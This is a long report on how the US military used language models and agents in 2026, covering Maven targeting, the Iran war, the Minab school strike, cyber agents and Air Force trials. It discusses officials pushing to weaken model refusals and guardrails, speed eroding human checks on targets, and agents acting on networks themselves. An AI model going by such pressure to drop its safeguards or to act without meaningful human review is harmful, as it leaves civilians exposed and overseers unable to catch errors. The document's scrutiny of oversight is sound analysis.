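### Agents, and what the portal still lacks

Since 10 March 2026, staff have been able to build agents with Google's Agent Designer, which requires no programming. The agents can take in data from various sources, and staff can share them with colleagues. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using them for tasks such as writing after-action reports and analysing financial data. Stanley told Congress about agents that search the US Code and others that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". A mistake in that guidance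 could do much more damage than a mistake in a travel form.

Officials have given different figures for the number of agents. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000, Stanley said in May that over 60,000 had been deployed, and the CDAO spoke in June of hundreds of thousands. Part of the difference may be agents that people built but never shared. The Pentagon also reported 870,000 agent sessions in its May post. For 60,000 to 100,000 agents, that averages only about nine to fifteen sessions each, so many were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped.

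In September, two officials with access to the portal gave very different accounts of it in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). One uses AI for "anything I can" and won't see staff who haven't run their work through it at least once. The official admits that AI is far from perfect, and sees the rule partly as a way to make people learn a new skill.

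The other official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This official said GenAI.mil lacked a programming interface for other software to call the models, the ability to build agents, and access to the official's email inbox.

The complaint about agents is puzzling, because Agent Designer had been available for six months, and in July a team from the CDAO had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The official may not have known about the tool, or may have meant something more capable. An agent that can only work on the files people give it is much less useful than one that can read a request in an inbox, look up the answer in another system and draft the reply. The second kind of agent needs the connections the official said were missing, and Agent Designer's arrival did not resolve that problem. ChatGPT Mil also launched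 with limited features, with more to follow. Harper reported later in September that Stanley was still working out how to fit agents into the Department's work, and worried that there would not be enough computing power as companies put AI into everything.

### Evidence of time saved

The 20-minute comparison is one person's estimate, and it reflects more than the choice of model. "Government systems" may include slow computers and separate logins. The two kinds of work may also have differed, since the official could not properly have used controlled information with Claude at home. Still, a twelvefold gap is large enough that the Department should want to know the cause.

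The savings officials claim for GenAI.mil are no better measured. The CDAO said staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days" but did not say which tasks, or how it had timed them. Glassman doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

Glassman is right that the effect on a workforce of 3 million would be difficult to isolate, but the effect on a single task would be much easier to measure. The Department could give two similar teams the same reporting assignment, let one use the portal, and compare the hours each spent, including checking, and the errors left in the final versions. Until it publishes such a comparison, the near-daily use of AI by half a million people is better evidence that the portal is useful than any of the claimed savings, although some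 of those people have managers who insist on it.

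## Intelligence analysis, planning and cyber work on classified networks

The best-documented use of language models on classified networks is in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Its main screen is a map of ships, aircraft, troops and possible targets, and an officer can move between drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents without changing programs. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS and the fullest public description of the software, takes that number from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The paper also draws on unpublished Palantir documents, so part of its account is the supplier's view of its own product.

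### Two kinds of AI in one program

Maven's older AI is the image recognition that Project Maven began with. It draws a yellow box around each object it finds in satellite or drone imagery and labels it, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The software can count objects such as trucks, but it can't read written reports about them.

A language model can read the report. Maven uses such models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects them to users and their data. CSIS lists several tools built on the platform. Maven Threads answers questions about uploaded documents, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that call a model. Another feature helps staff search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies,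 which is normally slow work.

The two kinds of AI also work together. Once the image software has turned a picture into a record (for example, a ship at a given position and time), a language model can search thousands of such records as it would any other text. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can find patterns in these detections over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Intent is much harder to check than a detection, because an analyst can see from the picture whether a yellow box contains a ship but not why the ship is there.

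It is hard to tell how much the language model adds. An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster, but CSIS reports no method for either figure. The best-known measurement comes from the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Claude only became available in Palantir's classified software in November 2024, so that result mostly reflects image recognition and having the data in one place. Cutting the time analysts spend gathering data doesn't require a language model. Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, has said that gathering data used to take 97 per cent of their time, leaving 3 per cent for analysis.

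### From a ship on a map to a list of options

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, publicly demonstrated how Maven handles a military target. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that three mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a task, and the software then proposed courses of action. A former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial".

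Suppose a regional command is watching a stretch of sea where an undersea data cable has failed twice in a year. Software draws a box around each vessel it detects in satellite images and labels it by type, such as trawler or tanker. An analyst then goes through the boxes and corrects the wrong labels. This review doesn't catch ships the software missed, because they have no boxes to prompt the analyst to look for them.

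Maven then shows these detections beside the positions that ships broadcast by radio. One vessel near the cable is not broadcasting, and the software matches it to a ship that left a nearby port two days earlier. A doubtful match can look the same on the map as a certain one, so the analyst should compare pictures of the two. A wrong match would give this vessel another ship's owner and history.

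Next, the analyst asks the language model which vessels have stopped near the cable in the past six months and what is known about them. The model searches the records and reports, and answers that this ship has stopped there three times and that two reports link its owner to a foreign navy. The analyst opens both reports and finds that they support the claim about the owner. However, both repeat the same original tip, so they don't corroborate each other. The search also missed a coast guard log in which the ship's crew reported a failing engine, and checking the sources a model cites doesn't reveal this kind of omission.

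A planning officer now asks the model for options, and it drafts four: keep watching by satellite, send a patrol aircraft, ask a neighbouring country's coast guard to hail the ship, or warn the cable's owner. The officer checks that an aircraft is available, and a lawyer checks that the flight would be legal. All four treat the ship as a possible threat. Nobody has suggested offering it help, because the summary left out the coast guard log.

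The commander gets one page and chooses the patrol aircraft. Several people have done their checks properly by this point, but the commander still has incomplete information. A staff without AI could make the same mistake, though someone who had spent two days going through the files would have a better idea of what they had not looked at.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and notes that analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels. That validation is a good safeguard for the labelled yellow boxes, but it doesn't cover the model's summary or its list of options, where the most serious errors are omissions.

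### From document review to several models

When Claude became available on secret systems in 2024, Palantir and Anthropic mostly described it as a help with reading and sorting information. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the companies also promised officials would keep "their decision-making authorities".

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it in June. By then agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had deployed it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* noted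 that the intended work had grown to include strategic planning and operational support as well as intelligence analysis, and that Anthropic had trained the models to "refuse less" when handling classified material. In July Anthropic wrote that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows" on classified networks. These are a supplier's descriptions of what its product is for, and they reveal little about how often anyone used it for planning. In early 2026 the press reported that the military had used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran.

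Until then, Claude was the only language model in Maven. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but few of those models had permission to run on classified networks. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, it reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to put their models on those networks. In September Emil Michael said that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael offered no measurements, and he was the official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Users were also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whichever Claude model the Department had last installed.

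Michael's argument for having several models is stronger than his evidence about which one users prefer. A military that depends on one developer has no alternative if that developer falls behind, even if the two are on good terms. But switching models also means more testing, because a function that staff built and tested in Maven Logic with Claude may behave differently with ChatGPT.

A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's agreement allows the company to place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Engineers working beside the users could learn about faults that the company would never see from outside a classified network.

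Computing power is another limit. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that the Department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It wants to build its own centres under a programme called AI Arsenal, but was still asking Congress for the money that month. Stanley told Congress that the largest sites would train models on classified data, while regional ones would adapt models to local needs, such as the dialects in intercepted conversations.

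### How widely the military uses Maven

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. The war probably did attract users, but Palantir says the number had already been doubling every six months for more than two years, which is at least as fast as the growth between January and September.

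In May, Stanley testified that the number of users had increased fourfold during the war, but he put the total at just "over 50 thousand", about the same as Mazol's figure for January. The fourfold increase may refer to a smaller group, such as users at Central Command, or the total may have been out of date. None of these figures measures how many people use Maven's language model rather than only its map.

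Palantir said in May 2024 that its new Maven contract would initially cover five combatant commands. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all eleven were using the software by March 2026. The Marine Corps expanded its licence on 1 October, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reported that the Corps has opened Maven to all its commands and organisations. Maven is also being used for more tasks. Stanley said in September that the Department was adding data on supplies, budgets and unit readiness, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The war had shown that planners needed to see which munitions they would have over the next 90 days.

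On 9 March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, meaning a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget and therefore more secure funding. Feinberg wrote that the change would also bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clarify who was responsible for the system's performance. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the timetable seemed aggressive, though she thought Maven was growing because people liked it. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

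By early August an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, was running the programme, but the Department said it was still evaluating "programmatic options". Sources told DefenseScoop that the Department had disclosed very little progress beyond "fragmented deployments" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). An official did not say whether every command could use the latest version. The statement "Every combatant command uses Maven" may therefore cover anything from a headquarters that relies on it to one with a few accounts.

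The Army has been preparing an eight-hour practical course for operators, according to the US Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. That is probably enough time to learn the map and menus, but noticing what a fluent summary has left out takes experience with both the software and the subject.

### Agents for planning and analysis

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, and he wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. Agent Network matters most for planning. Hegseth wanted its agents to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

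The Department announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Palantir provides the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies technology to coordinate the agents. Perez, a reporter at MeriTalk, wrote that the network would first be used for decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units would share one network of agents instead of each building its own.

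"Launch" seems to have meant the start of a project rather than of regular use. The Department of War described most of the benefits in the future tense and promised testing "throughout development and fielding". It did not say how many users the agents had or give an example of a decision they had supported.

Other projects for the commands were at a similar stage in May. Stanley told Congress that the CDAO and European Command were still developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, and that the CDAO was funding work on a supply-planning tool for the Pacific. Staff definitely use agents in large numbers only on GenAI.mil, where the agents do unclassified office work. Maven Agent Studio lets users work with AI assistants on classified networks, but neither Palantir nor the Department has published the number of assistants.

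The Department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This limit is important, but it still leaves the agents a lot of influence. In the cable example, an analyst chose the question, whereas an agent that scans constantly also selects what to bring to a commander's attention. Commanders can't overrule an omission they don't know about. Speed makes this worse, because if options arrive in seconds and checking them properly takes an hour, a busy staff will be tempted to skip the check.

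Hegseth openly favoured speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. There is a serious case for this view, since an enemy may act before American testers finish, and an old model makes mistakes that a newer one would avoid. Hegseth told the CDAO to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took about six months to reach the unclassified portal, though later versions can reuse the environment built for it. He also listed testing among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. These steps are hard to reconcile with the rigorous testing that the Department later promised for Agent Network.

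The CDAO itself has since changed its name. It became the Super Intelligence Office in November, Newsroom America reported.

### Cyber work

Far less is public about cyber operations. Anthropic's policy for military suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an adversary's networks), but that does not show whether the Department used Claude for them.

The clearest reports concern Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for a general release and gave access to only about 40 organisations. Two unnamed sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were too. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. At the time, the Department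 was arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security.

Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In June the *Financial Times* reported, again from anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence work. According to a summary of that report in Small Wars Journal (2026), nobody had confirmed that Mythos was used in offensive missions.

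The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had given government partners access to Mythos and was often in touch with several agencies about how to use it. However, the court relied on news reports for its information about the NSA. The agency probably has the model, since separate reports agree that it does, but what it uses the model for is unknown. Mythos finds weaknesses, which the NSA could use either to repair American networks or to enter foreign ones.

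The Army has been more open about cyber defence. Under Project Griffin, it was looking in August for companies to build agents that would read data from sensors across its networks and automatically act against intruders. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" plans for a whole cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts.

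Project Griffin's agents would act on the network themselves, whereas an agent that only does analysis warns a person about an intruder and leaves the response to them. The agents could stop an attack before a person had read the alert, but they could also mistakenly cut off a legitimate user just as quickly. They could become targets too. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an Army official said in Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

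## Use in combat operations and weapons

The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools in its 2026 war with Iran but has not named the models. Reports that Claude supported that war and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, come mostly from anonymous sources. None of them described a language model firing a weapon.

### The raid on Venezuela

The military used Claude during the Maduro raid as well as in preparing for it, according to two people with knowledge of the operation cited in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). No Americans died, while Cuba and Venezuela each said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so one guess is that it did the same here.

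The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had accessed Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The newspaper could not establish Claude's exact role in the Maduro raid, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Two days after its first story, Axios also reported that the access was through Palantir, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). CSIS refers only to an "unspecified Palantir system", so the software may not have been Maven.

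The Defense Department declined to comment for Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, and Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation. The closest thing to official confirmation came in March, when the Pentagon's Emil Michael recalled on a podcast his alarm that a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software in "the next fight like this one", according to Fortune (2026). The remark strongly implies that Claude had some part in the raid, but does not indicate what that part was.

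An unnamed source told Fox News that Anthropic had "visibility" into classified use and was confident that all of it complied with the company's policy. This appears to conflict with the district court's later finding that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. If the company was confident, it was probably relying on what its partners or the Department had told it.

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February, and the Americans struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using a variety of "advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He said that work that used to take hours or even days now took seconds, but that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not identify any of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's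 *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

Cooper repeated the point at a Pentagon briefing in April, saying that he had met teams who used AI "every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). In *STATEMENT FROM ADM. BRAD COOPER BEFORE THE HOUSE COMMITTEE ON ARMED SERVICES*, Cooper (2026) reported over 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat, again without naming an AI tool.

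Three anonymous sources familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that Claude was embedded in the system, which was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Maven with Claude daily, according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), The News International's reprint of the Post's story. The Wall Street Journal listed the tasks as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026).

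According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic agreed that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but said that the model did not draw up target lists. The source had a reason to protect the company, and the information must have been second-hand. When Anthropic sued in March, its lawyers cited press reports for the claim that the military had used its products in the attack.

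Claude was the only language model in Maven when the war began, so any language-model work there in the first days was almost certainly Claude's. This is less certain for later months because the Pentagon was replacing Claude. ChatGPT or Grok may have supported some of the later strikes.

### Where a language model could enter the targeting process

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how an American command plans strikes, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with the available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders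 for the units that will carry it out.

The table divides that work into seven steps and gives the evidence that a language model took part in each during the Iran war.

| Step | What happens | Evidence of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts and software search images, signals and reports | Unnamed sources report that Claude helped with intelligence assessments |
| Identify | Analysts work out what a site is and who uses it | Unnamed sources disagree about Claude's role |
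| Prioritise | Staff rank the targets and choose weapons | Unnamed sources credit Maven; Claude's share is unclear |
| Check legality | A lawyer advises the commander | A report of AI use that names no model |
| Approve | A commander accepts or rejects the target | None; officials say that people decide |
| Strike | A crew or operator launches the weapon | None |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage | Unnamed sources report AI use; older software can do this |

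Much of the disagreement comes from treating Maven and Claude as the same thing. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprinted Washington Post investigation, reports that before the war Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials who gave a similar account and said that Maven also helped to choose the weapons. But Maven could do much of this without a language model. CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm that compares aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, which is ordinary calculation.

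Defense One concludes that Claude was an add-on to Maven. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model, and Joshi says Claude helped coordinate the other parts without directly recommending targets. Two of the Post's sources gave Claude more credit, saying that pairing it with Maven had cut battle planning from weeks to real time.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Suppose Maven's image software flags a warehouse, and an analyst asks Claude to summarise the files on it. The summary includes two visits last month by trucks from a missile unit, and the analyst may put the warehouse on a target list because of it. It would then be honest for an Anthropic employee to say that Claude does not choose targets and for an officer to say that it helps to identify them.

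There is less evidence about the use of AI in legal checks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. The tool is presumably a language model, since the rules are text. Such a model could quickly find the rule against attacking a school, but the rule would not protect a school that the file described as a factory.

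No account of the Iran war describes a language model approving a target or releasing a weapon. In the Department's public demonstrations of Maven, however, a user can also compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. A person can therefore go from using the model to ordering a strike in a few clicks.

### The school in Minab and other civilian deaths

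On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

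People suspected almost at once that AI was involved, partly because the public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun only days earlier. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats had written to ask whether Maven picked the school.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by about 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school was nevertheless on an American target list. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that it was listed as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the military had confused the two buildings.

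On 11 March the New York Times reported that the military's own investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had probably used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Later reporting pointed more towards human failure. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the information never reached the people who developed targets. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, said that everyone there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the centre had stopped its work updating the list.

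*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this conclusion to former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The officials pointed to outdated data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. A former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list after decades of American planning for a war with Iran.

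If the school was an old entry, the original mistake was made before Claude was available on any classified network. American forces also made deadly mistakes before they had language models. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Maven may still have contributed to the strike. Hundreds of new locations went onto the target list in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. Even if the school was an old entry, Maven may have passed it along with coordinates and a priority, which could make a ten-year-old description look current. The software might also have prevented the strike, because computers can compare thousands of listed buildings with recent pictures and public maps much faster than people can.

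By mid-July the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described growing pressure from Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. President Trump had said a few weeks before mid-July, "I don't think it was us." By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the August 2021 strike in Kabul and gave details in under a month.

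By then, reporters had established that an American missile hit the school and that American records about the building were wrong. They had not established whether Maven had nominated the school as a target or whether anyone had consulted Claude about it.

The US military may not always know whether it used AI in a particular strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents the case as apparently the first in which the military had officially acknowledged killing a civilian with AI's help. If the spokesperson was right, the military cannot compare mistakes in strikes with and without AI, so nobody can show whether the tools make bombing safer or more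 dangerous.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where American forces made early use of military AI. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. Wars can become deadlier for many reasons, so the timing does not prove that the software caused the increase. Early Maven also used image recognition, so the study provides little evidence about language models.

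### Human approval at speed

Central Command's best argument for using AI is that it gives people more time to think. Its spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that the tools did the initial screening of incoming data, letting analysts concentrate on verification (report reprinted in Jewish World Review). Under existing procedure, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and usually a three-star commander approves it before a strike, whether or not AI suggested it.

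Speed can also save lives. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A military that finds a missile launcher quickly may also destroy it before it fires. By 10 March Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though nobody has worked out how much of that was due to AI.

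People get more time to check targets only if commanders use the hours saved for checking. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said the military mainly used these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If an analyst who used to prepare two targets a day now prepares twenty, each one gets less attention.

Cooper's figures work out at about 355 strikes a day. At five minutes each, a commander would need almost 30 hours to review one day's strikes. This does not show that anyone rushed, because several officers can share the work, one approval can cover several strikes, and staff had prepared many of the targets long before the war. But no single commander could have examined the evidence for every strike, so commanders must often have relied on the target file when approving one.

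Three people who knew the vetting process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets might not have been vetted again. A target approved years ago, or last month from a years-old description, still has human approval, but the person approving it could not have known about a change that nobody had recorded.

Defense One cites Minab as evidence that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the slower process had also missed the school for about a decade, but it could have removed the last good chance to notice the mistake. Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, was probably responsible for keeping the entry current. A person familiar with targeting told the Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed those responsible.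 The military was adding analysts to vet targets as the war went on, which suggests that commanders also saw a problem.

Critics also warned at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In March, Jack Shanahan had said that as the pressure to find targets grows, the military needs checks that catch mistakes before they kill civilians. He said the biggest challenge was feeding accurate, current data into the model.

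Human approval is a meaningful safeguard when the approver can see where a claim came from and how old it is, has time to ask for another look, and sometimes says no. The most useful evidence would be how many proposed targets officers rejected, and why. Cooper has not given such figures, but has said that people make the decisions. That is probably true, but an officer also approved the school as a target.

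It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the pace of the bombing. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Cooper described the early campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. These comparisons conflict unless they measure different things. The number of aircraft and missiles available, Israeli intelligence and years of planning must account for some of the increase.

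The pace of the strikes did not decide the war. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed. Feldstein said leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are much older than language models. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for a person to pull the trigger. These guns use radar and fixed rules rather than a language model. A cruise missile is simpler in one respect, because a person chooses its target. Eight munitions experts who reviewed video for the Post said the weapon that struck near the Minab school appeared to be a Tomahawk cruise missile.

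Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company makes semi-autonomous drones, said the missile that struck the school in Iran had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, but any accurate weapon will hit the wrong target if it is given the wrong coordinates.

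The Iran war was also the first in which American forces used LUCAS drones, which fly into their targets and explode. Cooper told Congress that, for a given effect, such weapons cost about a tenth as much as those the military had traditionally used for similar missions. Neither he nor DefenseScoop linked the drones to a language model. Brennan also treats the technologies as separate, describing Claude as a "reasoning layer" inside Maven and crediting Lattice, software from the weapons company Anduril, with combining sensor data and supporting autonomous operations.

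Interpreting voice commands is a more plausible use of a frontier model in a drone system than steering the aircraft. An operator might say, "Send four drones to watch the bridge, and stay away from the village." Speech software turns the words into text, and the language model turns the text into computer-readable instructions that specify four aircraft, a location, a height and an area to avoid. Conventional flight software then flies the drones. The language model does not need to run on board, and the most capable models need far more computing power than a small aircraft can carry.

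In a swarm of drones that coordinate their movements, conventional software can keep the aircraft from colliding and divide the search area among them. A language model would let one person direct the whole swarm without programming each drone's route.

The risk is that the model mistranslates the operator's order. If there are two bridges, it may pick the wrong one and direct every drone there. A sensible design would show the operator the chosen bridge on a map and wait for confirmation before sending anything. That protects against a misinterpreted order to watch a bridge. For an order to attack, the operator also needs to know what is on the bridge, which a map marker cannot show.

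Marketing material could use "voice control of a drone swarm" to describe models with very different levels of authority, which matter more than whether someone can talk to the model. A model that converts "watch the bridge" into coordinates is an interface, but one that receives "stop the enemy crossing" and decides which vehicles to attack is selecting targets, even if a separate program releases the weapon.

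The Pentagon planned an Autonomous Warfare Command in a November 2026 memo, but the name does not imply that any of its drones would use a frontier model. The drones could rely entirely on navigation software and image recognition, while the command used language models to write maintenance reports.

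## What tests show about the models in military tasks

No one has published an error rate from combat, so the best figures on how well the tools work come from experiments. Some compare planning software with officers, while others put language models in charge of imaginary countries or record how people respond to a machine's advice.

### The Air Force's planning trials

Since April 2025 the Air Force has run a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Over two weeks, programmers from several companies write software for battle managers, the airmen who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The battle managers try the software and comment on it as it develops. The Air Force then compares how they perform with and without it.

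The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 trials covered one. In the first trial, the software suggested actions against a target. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force said that staff made decisions seven times faster. ExecutiveGov reported that battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

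DASH 2, in July 2025, tested AI tools for choosing weapon systems for targets. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That is far more than a crew could read, so the order in which the software ranks them matters a great deal.

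Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said the AI took about eight seconds and the crew 16 minutes, which would make the AI 120 times faster. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he also said the AI produced ten options and the crew three, far short of a 30-fold increase. The two officers may have been describing different tools or stages of the work.

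The general acknowledged that some of the plans were not viable. He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure is not a test result.

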